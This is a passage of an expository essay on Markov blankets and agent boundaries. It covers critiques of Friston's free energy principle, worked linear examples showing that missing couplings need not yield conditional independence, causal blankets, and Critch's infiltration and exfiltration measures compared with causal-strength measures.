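Co-parents, the other parents of the inside's children, cause a different problem, which Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate with the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's intention moves a hammer, the hammer excites neurons in the patient's spinal cord, and these neurons make the leg kick. The patient can also kick on purpose, through a command from the cortex to the same neurons. If the cortical command is the internal state, its blanket consists of the patient's intention (its parent), the spinal neurons (its child) and the hammer (the child's other parent).

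The doctor's hammer is therefore part of the patient's boundary. Under Friston's rule, the hammer is a sensory state because the doctor's intention influences it, and the patient's intention is an active state because it has no external parent. Counting the spinal neurons as internal does not solve the problem, because their child is the movement of the leg, so the blanket must also include anything else that might move the leg, such as another person kicking it.

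The hammer is in the blanket because the spinal neurons are a collider, which both the hammer and the cortex can cause to fire. Someone who knows that the neurons fired and that no hammer struck can infer that the cortex sent a command. A causal boundary does not need to include the hammer. If an experimenter holds the patient's intention and the spinal neurons fixed, nothing the doctor does will change the cortical command, and changing the command will not move the leg. Likewise, a causal boundary in the row of particles needs only particles 4 and 7.

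Bruineberg and colleagues quote several papers on the free energy principle that describe the blanket as the parents and children of the inside, leaving out co-parents. This suggests that the blanket is meant to be a causal boundary, even though the papers define it by conditional independence.

A defender could reply that the graph is too coarse. A hammer strikes a tendon and stretches a muscle, which sends a signal along a sensory nerve to the spinal cord. If the graph included these steps, the co-parent would be the nerve signal, which is much easier to accept as part of the patient. Bruineberg and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that it makes the blanket depend on how finely someone draws the graph. They quote Anderson (2017), who argues that anyone looking for the last cause before the brain will end up at the nearest synapse, or at the ions passing through the last gate.

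### One boundary or several

Philosophers of mind disagree about how many boundaries a mind has, and Jakob Hohwy argues for one. On his view, the mind begins at the receptors that sense the outside world, the position of the limbs and the state of the organs, and it ends mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain's outgoing signals arrive. Given the states of this blanket and the brain's prior expectations, nothing further out, including the rest of the body, adds information about what the system will do. A mind with this boundary could not distinguish two causes that produced the same sensory input, so an evil demon could deceive it.

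In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark describes Hohwy's position and rejects it. Clark had argued earlier that minds can extend beyond the brain into the body and tools. He agrees that agents have boundaries, but thinks the Markov property does not pick out a single or fixed one. Blankets lie inside other blankets, they change over time, and which one a theorist emphasises depends on what she wants to explain.

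Part of Clark's case comes from experiments on the face. Havas and colleagues (2010) found that stiffening people's faces with Botox slowed their reading of emotional sentences. Neal and Chartrand (2011) used a gel that enhanced facial feedback and found the opposite effect on speed. Clark takes this as evidence that normal processing of emotional language involves the face itself, not just the brain's commands to it.

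Hohwy could accept both results, however, because on his account feedback from the face arrives through receptors, like any other sensory input. The experiments are interventions that show the face influences reading, which he and Clark can both accept. A blanket at the receptors and a blanket at the skin could both pass the probabilistic test, so the test can't be used to decide which of them encloses the mind.

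Biologically minded writers have mostly agreed with Clark about the number of boundaries. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, argue that every living system has a Markov blanket, and that these systems can assemble themselves into a larger one with its own blanket. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* adds that a blanket need not coincide with the organism's biophysical boundary.

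Bruineberg and colleagues find a tension in the work of Ramstead and colleagues (2019), who describe blankets in one passage as the result of a system's own dynamics but write in another of "placing" a blanket around *Homo sapiens*. If the theorist decides where to place the blanket, the organism has not drawn its own boundary, and it becomes harder to use blankets to settle where a mind ends, which Kirchhoff and Kiverstein set out to do in 2019.

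The soup's blanket looked like a membrane partly because its particles have positions and interact only with their neighbours. Thomas Parr's commentary, *What's special about space?* (2022), argues that how we interpret a blanket depends on the model that determines it, and considers which models have blankets that are physical boundaries. Short-range influence is plausibly one requirement. If particle 5 in the row also exchanges influence with particle 20, the blanket gains particles 19, 20 and 21, and part of it lies far from the inside. A person on the telephone similarly exchanges influence with someone far away.

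### Map and territory

Bruineberg and colleagues trace most of these difficulties to a confusion between Pearl blankets, which are features of a model, and Friston blankets, which are supposed to be real boundaries. They compare Pearl blankets to the contour lines on a map and Friston blankets to mountains and rivers. For the soup, they distinguish the real soup in which life might have begun, Friston's simulation of it, and the table of couplings he extracted from the simulation. Friston found the blanket in the table, and they argue that attributing one to the real soup mistakes a property of the model for a property of the thing modelled. They also note that Pearl defined blankets for graphs without loops, whereas the soup's particles influence each other in both directions, and that the literature offers no formal justification for extending the definition to such cases.

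"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" distinguishes two projects that both use the word "blanket". In *inference with a model*, a scientist uses a graph to reason about a system, and uses the blanket to identify which variables she can ignore. This saves her work whether or not the blanket matches anything in the world. In *inference within a model*, one part of the graph is the agent and another is its environment, and the theorist asks when the agent comes to infer the environment's state.

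Only the second project could show where an agent ends, but Bruineberg and colleagues argue that it needs metaphysical premises that the mathematics does not supply. They also suggest a more modest use of the soup, as an idealised model of how a boundary might emerge. Other researchers have studied self-maintaining patterns in the Game of Life, a simple grid-based simulation, in much the same way.

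Comparing Markov blankets to contour lines can make them seem more arbitrary than they are, though the comparison is fair to the more extravagant claims about them. A hillside has no lines on it, but it does have heights, which a surveyor can get wrong. Similarly, once someone has chosen the variables and the period over which to measure them, it is a matter of fact whether the inside and the outside are independent given the blanket. The choice of variables and of what counts as the inside is arbitrary. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) take a similar middle position in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*. They welcome the distinction between instrumental and ontological readings but see a continuum between them, where Bruineberg and colleagues see a sharp division. Kiefer and Hohwy challenge the critique from the realist side in *Bayesian realism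 and structural representation*.

In *The Emperor Is Naked*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) organise their response to the 35 commentaries around three questions: whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets, what using them commits a researcher to believing about the world, and what they can explain. They end by criticising the indiscriminate use of both Markov blankets and the free energy principle.

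Another commentary, *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), objects that the flexible definition of Friston blankets obscures the difference between observing and intervening. An agent needs a causal model of its surroundings to distinguish the effects of its own actions from events that would have happened anyway, and it also needs to represent the boundary between itself and those surroundings. The commentary therefore locates the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

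## Does the absence of direct influence make two systems conditionally independent?

In Friston's 2013 argument, internal and external states do not directly influence each other. Internal states also do not directly influence sensory states, and external states do not directly influence active states. He treated these missing influences as enough to make the sensory and active states a Markov blanket. Philosophers dispute what such a blanket would mean, but whether the missing influences produce one is a mathematical question. They do in an acyclic graph where each variable appears once, but usually don't in a system that runs continuously.

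### A linear example

Let η be a quantity outside an agent, b one on its boundary and μ one inside it. These are the usual letters in this literature, and they correspond to E, S and V above. Over a short time dt, the three quantities change by

dη = −η dt + noise,
db = (−b + η) dt + noise,
dμ = (−μ + b) dt + noise.

η, b and μ all drift back towards zero, but b also follows η, and μ follows b. Independent noise adds variance to each at a rate of 2 per unit of time. Neither μ nor η appears in the other's equation of motion, so neither directly influences the other. The boundary b passes the causal test because, if an experimenter holds b at 1, μ settles around an average of 1 whatever anyone does to η, and η doesn't respond to μ.

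Left alone, the system reaches a steady state, in which the three values keep changing but their joint distribution does not. It is a normal distribution with averages of zero, so the variances and covariances describe it completely. Let M be the matrix of coefficients in the equations of motion and Σ the matrix of variances and covariances. They satisfy the *Lyapunov equation*,

MΣ + ΣMᵀ = −2I,

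where I is the identity matrix. The left side is the rate at which the drift changes the spread, and the right side cancels what the noise adds. For η alone the equation reads −2 var(η) = −2, so var(η) = 1. For η and b it reads −2 cov(η,b) + var(η) = 0, so cov(η,b) = 1/2. The remaining entries follow in the same way: var(b) = 3/2, cov(η,μ) = 1/4, cov(b,μ) = 7/8 and var(μ) = 15/8.

The covariance of η and μ once b is known is

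cov(η,μ | b) = cov(η,μ) − cov(η,b) × cov(b,μ) / var(b) = 1/4 − 7/24 = −1/24.

This isn't zero, so η and μ are dependent given b, although neither acts directly on the other. An observer who sees that b = 1 should expect μ to be about 0.58. If she then learns that η = 1, she should lower that to 0.55, and if she learns that η = −1, she should raise it to 0.65. The dependence is slight, about 0.001 bits.

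The dependence arises because μ lags behind b, so it still depends on earlier values of b, which the present value does not reveal. If η is high for a given b, then b has probably been rising, so its earlier values were probably lower, and μ is probably lower too. The whole history of b determines everything that b has contributed to μ. The rest of μ comes from its own noise, which is independent of η, so conditioning on the history restores independence here.

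In a normal distribution, two quantities are independent given all the others exactly when their entry in the inverse covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹, is zero. Neither η nor μ acts directly on the other, since both of their entries in M are zero, but their entry in Σ⁻¹ is 4/109, or about 0.037. In a snapshot of the system, knowing one therefore helps predict the other even when all the remaining quantities are known.

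Two systems can also be conditionally independent when one directly influences the other. Suppose η acts directly on μ with strength c, so that dμ = (−μ + b + cη) dt + noise. The conditional covariance becomes −1/24 + c/3, which is zero only if c = 1/8. With that value, the boundary passes the probabilistic test but fails the causal one, because raising η by 1 with b held fixed raises the average of μ by 1/8. As in the house with the heater, two contributions cancel, although here one of them is only a lag. They no longer cancel if we condition on b's history, which leaves a covariance between η and μ of about 0.04.

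Biologists often have only snapshots, since measuring a cell can destroy it. Snapshots are not enough to recover the couplings. With three variables, Σ has six distinct entries and M has nine, and *Identifiability in Continuous Lyapunov Models* (2022) points out that M is never unique without assumptions about its structure. For instance, the original chain has the same Σ as a system with couplings −Σ⁻¹, in which η and μ act on each other directly with strength −4/109. *Identifiability and Estimation in Continuous Lyapunov Models* (2026) adds a second equation, for statistics of higher order than covariance, to get more information from the same snapshots. This requires non-Gaussian noise, because those statistics are all zero in a Gaussian distribution.

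### When missing couplings do carry over

If the couplings are symmetric, so that any two quantities act on each other with equal strength, and every quantity receives the same amount of noise, the solution to the Lyapunov equation is Σ = −M⁻¹. The inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ is then −M, which has a zero wherever a coupling is missing.

For example, suppose η and b act on each other with strength 1/2, as do b and μ. The covariance of η and μ is then 1/2, each has a covariance of 1 with b, and the variance of b is 2. The conditional covariance of η and μ given b is therefore 1/2 − (1 × 1)/2 = 0. This result depends on both conditions. If the noise acting on η adds variance twice as fast, for instance, the conditional covariance becomes about −0.06.

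Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, note that a symmetric linear system settles into equilibrium. A film of the system at equilibrium would look statistically the same run backwards. Living things stay out of equilibrium by taking in energy, and much of their contact with their surroundings is one-sided. The sun, for example, affects a person's skin without being affected by it. Symmetric linear systems, in which missing couplings reliably produce a blanket, are therefore a poor model of an organism.

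### What the critics proved

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found two definitions of a Markov blanket in the literature on the free energy principle. The 2013 paper defines it by missing couplings, while later work defines it by conditional independence in the steady state. They proved that neither definition implies the other, using systems with one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable.

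In the first counterexample, every coupling that Friston's pattern allows has strength −2/3, and the forbidden couplings are absent. The external and internal variables still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the blanket (their entry in the inverse covariance matrix is −12/85). In the second counterexample, the allowed couplings have strength −1/2 and all four forbidden couplings are present, with a strength of about −0.08, yet the external and internal variables are exactly independent given the blanket.

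The average motion of such a system has a part that heads for more probable states and a *solenoidal* part that circulates among equally probable ones. Later versions of the theory assume that the solenoidal flow does not link certain groups of states. Biehl and colleagues show that if this assumption is added to Friston's pattern, sensory states can no longer act directly on internal states, nor active states on external ones. The four groups form a chain, external – sensory – active – internal, as they did in the row of particles. Biehl and colleagues doubt that "sensory" and "active" are still good names for the two middle groups.

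Biehl and colleagues also dispute the claim that the interior's state represents a correct belief about the outside. They construct systems in which no suitable belief exists, and others in which one exists but can be arbitrarily far from correct. Later papers attach the belief to the *most likely* internal state given the blanket. That state can be calculated from the blanket alone, so it is unclear why one should attribute the belief to the interior. Biehl and colleagues add that the general ideas may still be worth pursuing despite these problems.

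Aguilera and colleagues ask how common blankets are in linear systems with weak couplings and equal noise. They expand the inverse covariance matrix in powers of the coupling strength. Under Friston's pattern, the first-order term between inside and outside is zero, so a blanket exists to a first approximation. The second-order term is the sum, over all blanket variables, of each variable's influence on the outside times its influence on the inside, and this sum is generally not zero.

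The simplest case is a boundary that drives both sides, η ← b → μ, with each coupling equal to 1. The conditional covariance is then 1/4, a correlation of 0.2, because η and μ both carry the effect of the same past values of b. The same graph made η and μ independent given b when each variable appeared only once. The chain η → b → μ avoids the second-order term because b doesn't act on η. With both couplings equal to ε, its conditional covariance is −(ε⁴/16)/(1 + ε²/2), which is −1/24 when ε = 1 but only about −0.000006 when ε = 0.1.

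In *Conditional Independence in Stationary Diffusions*, Boege, Drton and colleagues (2024) prove which conditional independences a pattern of missing couplings guarantees. Their result covers a broad class of systems, including nonlinear ones, in which each variable has its own independent noise. The pattern guarantees that two variables are independent when they have no common ancestor, where a variable's ancestors are the variable itself and anything that influences it, directly or through others. Every conditional independence that the pattern guarantees follows from independences of this kind. The middle of a chain therefore need not screen off its ends as a blanket would, which Boege and colleagues describe as a radical difference from d-separation.

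If the inside, blanket and outside together include every variable, the absence of direct influence between inside and outside guarantees that they are conditionally independent given the blanket only when no chain of couplings connects them, even through the blanket. When such a chain exists, particular coupling strengths can still make them conditionally independent, as in the symmetric example. But an agent that interacts with its surroundings is connected to them by such a chain, so the absence of direct influence is never sufficient by itself.

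### Replies and weaker claims

According to Aguilera and colleagues, Friston, Da Costa and Parr's 2021 reply to Biehl and colleagues restricts the blanket to systems without particular solenoidal flows, but still allows circulation between sensory and external states, and between active and internal ones. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, mention another sufficient condition from this literature, strong dissipation, in which motion towards probable states dominates. Adding such conditions is a reasonable way to repair the theorem, but they are needed because missing couplings alone don't give a blanket. Aguilera and colleagues also find it unclear how the case with the remaining circulation leads to free energy minimisation.

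The other part of the reply is that the interpretation as inference holds only "in expectation", over many repetitions. Here Aguilera and colleagues separate two quantities that earlier papers had treated as the same. The first, the average flow, is the average rate at which a state changes when the blanket has a given value. The second is the rate at which the most likely state changes. In the symmetric system above, the most likely μ is always b/2. When b = 1, the average flow of μ is −1/2 + 1/2 = 0. But b is falling towards zero at an average rate of 1/2, so the most likely μ falls at a rate of 1/4.

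For weak couplings, Aguilera and colleagues find that the two quantities agree only if there is no noise and the agent observes its surroundings without affecting them. They compare the claim about averages to saying that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which does not determine what any one animal will do. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that earlier papers were ambiguous about the flow of the most likely state. They object to how the critique treats surprise and free energy, especially their gradients and minima. That dispute is about inference, and resolving it would not show that missing couplings imply a Markov blanket.

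A defender could make the weaker claim that blankets hold approximately in large systems with sparse couplings. The second-order term gives this some support, because it requires a blanket variable that acts on both the internal and the external member of a pair. If every variable acts on only a few others, most pairs have no such variable. But weak dependences can add up. Suppose b drives η and a hundred internal variables, each with its own noise. Given b, each internal variable has a correlation of 0.2 with η, but their average has a correlation of about 0.44, because averaging removes most of the separate noise and leaves the effect of b's past. A cell's membrane voltage acts on many ion channels, so the couplings may not be sparse at the boundary, where sparsity matters most to the claim.

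### Blankets made of whole paths

Since b's history restored independence in the chain, an obvious remedy is to define the blanket by histories from the start. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, require the whole path of the inside over some period to be independent of the whole path of the outside, given the whole path of the boundary. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, likewise describe the boundary as a Markov blanket "between stochastic processes".

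This definition gives different answers from the steady-state one, and they are not always more favourable. The table compares five small systems, all with the same noise as before. Couplings have strength 1 unless marked otherwise, and "history" means every value of b up to the present.

| System | cov(η,μ) given b now | cov(η,μ) given b's history | Does either of η and μ affect the other with b held fixed? |
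|---|---|---|---|
| η → b → μ | −0.04 | 0 | No |
| η → b → μ, plus η → μ at 1/8 | 0 | 0.04 | Yes |
| η ← b → μ | 0.25 | 0 | No |
| η → b ← μ | −0.125 | −0.13 | No |
| η ↔ b ↔ μ, all at 1/2 | 0 | −0.05 | No |

For the first three systems, conditioning on b's history agrees with the causal test, while conditioning on its present value gives the opposite answer. In the last two, η and μ both act on b, so its path is a common effect, and conditioning on it can make them dependent. An observer who sees b climbing faster than usual can infer that η or μ is high, and if she then learns that η is low, she should raise her estimate of μ. In the symmetric system, η and μ are independent given b's present value, but conditioning on its past as well makes them dependent again.

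Sandved-Smith and Da Costa first offer a general form of the equations in which the outside and the inside may both act on every part of the boundary, and they say that this form guarantees a blanket. The fourth and fifth systems have this form, so it does not guarantee one. They then divide the boundary into sensory and active paths, with the same missing influences as in Friston's pattern, which fixes the problem. The joint probability of all the paths is then a product of two factors, one without the internal path and the other without the external path. If the noises are independent, and the internal and external starting states are independent given the boundary's starting state, then the inside and outside are independent given both the sensory and active paths.

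With that division, missing couplings do imply a blanket, as Friston's argument requires. But an observer needs a complete record of the boundary over time, so a snapshot of a membrane no longer counts as a blanket. The result also depends on the assumption of independent noise, because a disturbance common to both sides leaves their paths dependent even given a complete record.

### Are "causal blankets" causal?

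Rosas and colleagues also work with histories, but for a different reason. A steady-state blanket requires any information that the inside and outside share at one moment to be present in the blanket at that moment, so the mutual information I(V;E) can't exceed I(V;S). Suppose a woman remembers the colour of a house she once lived in, and the house still stands. Her memory matches the house, but her present sensations and movements may not reflect it at all. Steady-state blankets rule out such memories. Rosas and colleagues credit Nathaniel Virgo with first noticing this problem.

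A *causal blanket* is a boundary between two processes, an agent and an environment, constructed from forecasts. Two possible pasts of the environment belong to the same group if they lead to the same forecast of the agent's next step, whatever the agent's own past has been. The sensory variable records only which group the environment's actual past belongs to. The active variable does the same for the agent's past and the environment's next step. Together the two variables form the blanket, which contains only information that helps to predict the other side.

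If the chain advances in small steps and μ is the agent, the causal blanket is b. The agent's own past and b's present value are enough to predict the next μ, even though η and μ are not independent given b's present value. Rosas and colleagues prove that every pair of processes has exactly one causal blanket, up to relabelling, even if the processes have not reached a steady state.

As in Friston's soup, someone must first specify what counts as the inside. Rosas and colleagues therefore propose a way to grade divisions of the world into agent and environment. They measure how much information the next steps of the two processes carry about each other, given both pasts. If they carry none, the two trajectories are independent given the blanket's trajectory. If they carry a lot, a loop of perception and action describes the system poorly.

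"Causal" here has Clive Granger's sense from economics, in which one process causes a second if forecasts of the second are better when they use the pasts of both processes than when they use the second's past alone. Rosas and colleagues state that their construction supports claims about what would happen under different conditions only if the records cover the whole system. Otherwise it supports only claims about prediction.

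Suppose someone tosses a fair coin at every step, but the records leave out the result. The environment E copies the result at once and the agent V copies it one step later, each correctly with probability 0.9. The environment's present state then predicts the agent's next state with 82% accuracy, and adding the agent's own past doesn't improve the prediction. Under the causal blanket definition, E therefore counts as what the agent senses. But if an experimenter forces E to be 1, the probability that V is 1 at the next step stays at 0.5.

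## Can a boundary be measured by the information that leaks past it?

A hidden coin toss can be mistaken for an influence of the environment on the agent only if the records omit it. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) avoids this omission by defining a boundary in terms of the complete state of the world. It divides that state into an organism and its surroundings, and measures how many bits cross the boundary at each time step.

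### Critch's definition

Let W be the state of the whole world at one moment, in full detail. Critch treats the world as a *Markov chain*, in which time advances in steps and the present state fixes the probabilities of the next one, so earlier states add nothing to a forecast. He then splits W into four components:

- the *viscera* V, which are the organism's interior;
- the *active boundary* A, the features of the boundary that the viscera mainly control, which one can read as actions;
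- the *passive boundary* P, the features that the environment mainly controls, which one can read as perceptions;
- the *environment* E, which is everything else.

Together the four determine W exactly and count nothing twice. They need not be separate regions of space.

A prime marks the next step, so V′ is the state of the viscera one step after V. Critch's diagram leaves out four of the sixteen possible arrows from the four present components to the four next ones: E → V′, E → A′, V → P′ and V → E′. The organism's next state then depends only on V, A and P, and the next state of its surroundings and senses depends only on A, P and E. Friston leaves out the same four influences.

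No real organism fits the diagram perfectly, so Critch measures how far it fails:

Infiltration = Aggₜ I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = Aggₜ I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

Infiltration is the information that the environment adds to a forecast of the viscera and actions, beyond what the organism's whole present state already provides. Exfiltration is the same quantity in the other direction. "Agg" stands for the method of combining the steps, such as an average or a maximum, and the choice can matter a lot. A boundary that leaks one bit once in a thousand steps has an average infiltration of 0.001 bits and a maximum of 1 bit.

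The lag that caused problems for steady-state blankets doesn't affect this measure, because Critch considers the next time step and conditions on the current states of both the inside and the boundary. In the chain η → b → μ, infiltration is zero if the time steps are small.

Requiring both measures to be zero is a slightly weaker condition than the diagram. Suppose a fresh coin toss at each step sets both V′ and E′. Nothing in the present state predicts the coin, so infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, yet the inside and the outside always match. The diagram rules this out because V′ and E′ have no common cause in it except the present state. A complete test would also check that I(V′, A′ ; P′, E′ | V, A, P, E) is zero.

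### Two parts of one boundary

The division into A and P prevents the boundary from becoming a common effect of the two sides. In the earlier xor example, the boundary is a single variable B with B′ = V xor E. If the inside V and the outside E are coins tossed afresh at every step, they share one bit per step given B's history. If the boundary has two parts, with A′ = V and P′ = E, the histories of V and E are independent given the histories of A and P. This remains true if A and P are noisy records, as long as their errors are independent.

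A shared variable also directly raises either infiltration or exfiltration, however it is labelled. If B counts as active, infiltration is 1 bit because B's next value depends on E, and if it counts as passive, exfiltration is 1 bit because its next value depends on V.

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, raised a related objection in the comments on *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, where he doubted that a boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts. He suggested defining the active part as the smallest part of the boundary that carries all the information flowing out of the viscera, and the perceptive part as the smallest that carries all the information flowing in from the environment. Together the two would cover the boundary, but they could overlap. He did welcome the directed arrows, because he had been thinking of screening off as symmetric and now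 considered that an important mistake.

Critch replied that his definition only requires identifying which side *mainly* controls each feature. He proposed deciding this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that credits each contributor with the average amount it adds across every order in which the contributors could join. Each feature would then go to either A or P. Garrabrant accepted that he had been responding to an older draft, but still thought this split was unrealistic because some features seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither.

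The xor boundary supports Garrabrant. Neither V nor E alone gives any information about B′, but together they determine it, so the Shapley value assigns each half a bit and they tie. A small bias towards one side would break the tie, but nearly a full bit would still leak. Critch's method can therefore divide almost any boundary, but it doesn't guarantee that the division separates the two sides well. Garrabrant's overlapping parts better describe a membrane that both sides influence, though using them would require changing the formulas for infiltration and exfiltration, which put each feature on only one side.

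Garrabrant also objected to treating viscera and boundaries as sets of physical nodes. He would rather treat them as features of the world, which is the aim of his work on factorisations. He thought it a mistake, too, to follow an organism along a single timeline, because he sees time itself as mostly a matter of what screens off what. In the 2024 dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, agrees that one global clock is inadequate. He would replace it with a partial order, which records only which events come causally before which.

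### Decisions that keep the boundary intact

A sealed flask can have a good boundary too, so Critch adds a requirement about behaviour. The viscera and boundary must together carry out a decision-making process that keeps the organism going as a thing with all three. Critch makes this definition circular on purpose, because systems whose decisions preserve them last longer and so become more common.

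He represents the process by a *decision rule* r, which takes the present V, A and P and returns probabilities for V′ and A′. The rule ignores E, so it can describe the organism perfectly only if nothing infiltrates. One of the measures of error that Critch suggests is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and those of the rule. If the average runs over the states that actually occur, this error splits into two terms:

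average D[ P(v′,a′ | v,a,p,e) ‖ r(v′,a′ | v,a,p) ]
= I(V′,A′ ; E | V,A,P) + average D[ P(v′,a′ | v,a,p) ‖ r(v′,a′ | v,a,p) ].

The second term is zero for the best possible rule, so infiltration is the error left when someone describes an organism as well as possible without looking at its environment.

Critch then asks for one rule, from a chosen family of rules, that describes the organism well over an entire period. A paramecium that swims into acid soon stops fitting any rule for paramecia, because its membrane dissolves. A good fit over a long period therefore implies both that the boundary held and that the organism's choices did not destroy it. He also defines a matching *situation rule* for the environment, which fits only if the surroundings remain hospitable, and compares this to an organism's niche.

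An organism can fit the definition well without deciding well. Critch rejects Friston's picture of organisms as minimisers of free energy, partly because he thinks many of them settle for what is good enough, and he allows a decision rule to be any function with the right inputs and outputs. If the family of rules is broad enough, it includes one for the chemicals in a sealed flask, which react with each other and leave the glass intact. Read literally, the definition then includes the flask, with little passing through its active and passive parts. Critch says that he is defining living systems, which are often not very agentic, but the flask is not alive either. The choice of rules would have to exclude it, and Critch leaves that choice open.

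### Does infiltration measure a causal leak?

Critch says that a good boundary "approximately causally separates" viscera from environment, but he measures the separation with conditional mutual information, which is probabilistic. A simple leak shows how much the difference matters. Suppose E is a fair bit that the viscera copy directly, so V′ = E, and V and A are unrelated to E. The copying bypasses the passive boundary P entirely, but P may still match E some of the time because both respond to the same earlier event further out.

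If P is unrelated to E, infiltration is 1 bit. If P matches E 90% of the time, an observer who knows P can predict V′ fairly well, and infiltration falls to 0.47 bits. If P always matches E, infiltration is zero. A perfect sensor hid a leak from the test of conditional independence in the same way. The leak is the same in all three cases, and only how well P predicts E changes. In the last case, a decision rule that sets V′ equal to P describes the organism without error, although P has no effect on V′.

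Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, propose a measure that avoids this problem. They treat each arrow of a causal graph as a wire, and define its strength by what happens when someone cuts it. The open end needs some input, so they feed it random values of the source variable, drawn with their usual frequencies but independently of everything else. The strength of the arrow is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original joint distribution and the one after the cut. For a leak from E to V′, with P as the other possible cause, this is

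C(E → V′) = Σ P(e, p, v′) log₂ [ P(v′ | e, p) / Σₓ P(v′ | x, p) P(x) ],

where x runs over the values of E. Their illustration is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also keener to get it. Cutting the arrow from the decision to get vaccinated to infection amounts to handing out the same number of doses at random.

In the copying example, the numerator is always 1, because E determines V′. The denominator is always 1/2, because a random input gives the right answer half the time. The strength is therefore log₂ 2 = 1 bit, however closely P follows E. Janzing and colleagues prove that the strength of an arrow equals the conditional mutual information plus a correction, which is never negative:

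| How often P matches E | Infiltration | Correction | Strength of E → V′ | Ay and Polani's information flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column uses an earlier measure by Ay and Polani, which keeps the formula for conditional mutual information but replaces its conditional probabilities with interventional ones. To measure the flow from E to V′, one imposes a value of P, sets E to each of its values, and sees how much E determines V′. Imposing P doesn't change E here, so E remains a fair bit and the flow is 1 bit.

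Janzing and colleagues object to this measure because it depends on how E and P came to be correlated. If P caused E, imposing P would also fix E, partly or wholly, and the flow would shrink to 0.47 bits or to zero, as infiltration does. The objection is weaker against a flow measure in Critch's model, where arrows run only from one step to the next, so imposing the present P cannot alter the present E.

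The correction is zero when E is independent of V′'s other causes, so infiltration correctly measures a leak that nothing in the organism could have predicted. Otherwise, infiltration can underestimate the leak but not overestimate it. A value of zero is therefore weak evidence that there is no leak, while a positive value is good evidence of one, provided that the variables include every common cause, as they do in Critch's model.

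Regulation can make infiltration zero even when the environment directly affects the interior. Let V′ = E xor P, and let P always match E. V′ is then always 0, much as a perfect heater keeps a house at a constant temperature, so infiltration is zero. But the strength of E → V′ is 1 bit, because V′ would be 1 half the time if a random input replaced E.

Memory can also hide a leak. Ay and Polani used two processes that copy each other at every step, V′ = E and E′ = V, to criticise *transfer entropy*, which expresses Granger's forecasting test in bits. Transfer entropy is zero here, because each process gets back its own earlier state. Infiltration conditions only on the present, and if the two processes start as independent fair coins, it is 1 bit at every step. If the organism also has a memory M that stores its previous state, M′ = V, then M equals E from the second step on. The organism's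 present state then already predicts V′, so infiltration drops to zero even though the copying has not changed. This is a serious defect in a measure meant for agents, since an agent that models its surroundings well will look better sealed than one that doesn't.

In the same example, it also matters where the leaking information came from. *Quantifying causal influences* counts everything that travels along an arrow. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that this does not separate what a variable inherited from its own causes from what originated in it. Part of what enters an organism results from its own earlier actions, and an arrow's strength does not distinguish that part from what originated outside.

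In computer security, a system leaks if an attacker who sees its outputs learns something about its secrets. But in an interactive system the attacker's observations can also influence later secrets, which makes the two dependent even if nothing about the secrets has escaped. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) gives an example in which all the mutual information comes from this feedback, and proposes measuring leakage by *directed information*, which separates the two directions of flow. Critch separates infiltration from exfiltration for much the same reason. However, Janzing and colleagues note that directed information fails as a causal measure in the same way as transfer entropy, because both condition on the receiving process's entire past.

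### Rare leaks and missing data

All of these measures except transfer entropy and directed information give the copying leak its full size when P is unrelated to E, but only because E equals 1 on half of the steps. Suppose instead that E is a poison present on one step in a thousand, and still passes straight into the viscera. With P unrelated to E, infiltration is about 0.011 bits. The strength of the arrow is also about 0.011 bits, because cutting it would rarely make a difference. Taking the maximum over time does not help, because the value at each step is already an average over what might have happened at that step. When the poison is present, learning this gives an observer about 10 bits about V′, but this happens too rarely to raise the average much.

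The *channel capacity* of this leak, the most information it could carry under any distribution of inputs, would be a full bit. Janzing and colleagues decide against using capacity because they want to measure the influence a variable actually has rather than its potential influence. They add that the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. For an engineer who wants to know whether a wall will hold, potential influence seems the better choice. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) recommends pairing a causal measure with an easily interpretable question that it answers, and defines a measure for specific values of the cause. "What happens to the cell if the poison is present?" is a question of that kind.

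To calculate the causal measures, one has to know how V′ responds to combinations of E and P that may never occur together. Ay and Polani show with an example that records cannot supply this. X and Y each copy a fair bit W, and Z takes both copies as inputs. In one version, Z always copies X. In the other, Z copies X when X and Y agree and is random when they differ. Because X and Y always agree, the two versions produce identical records, and the conditional mutual information between X and Z given Y is zero in both. The flow from X to Z with Y imposed is 1 bit in the first version and 0.31 bits in the second. Cutting the arrow from X to Z gives strengths of 1 bit and about 0.42 bits, respectively.

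Critch's model includes the missing knowledge because it assigns probabilities to what follows every state of the world, even states that never arise. He could therefore replace infiltration with a causal measure without changing the rest of his definition. A biologist who has only observed cells in their usual surroundings lacks this knowledge and could not make the same replacement.

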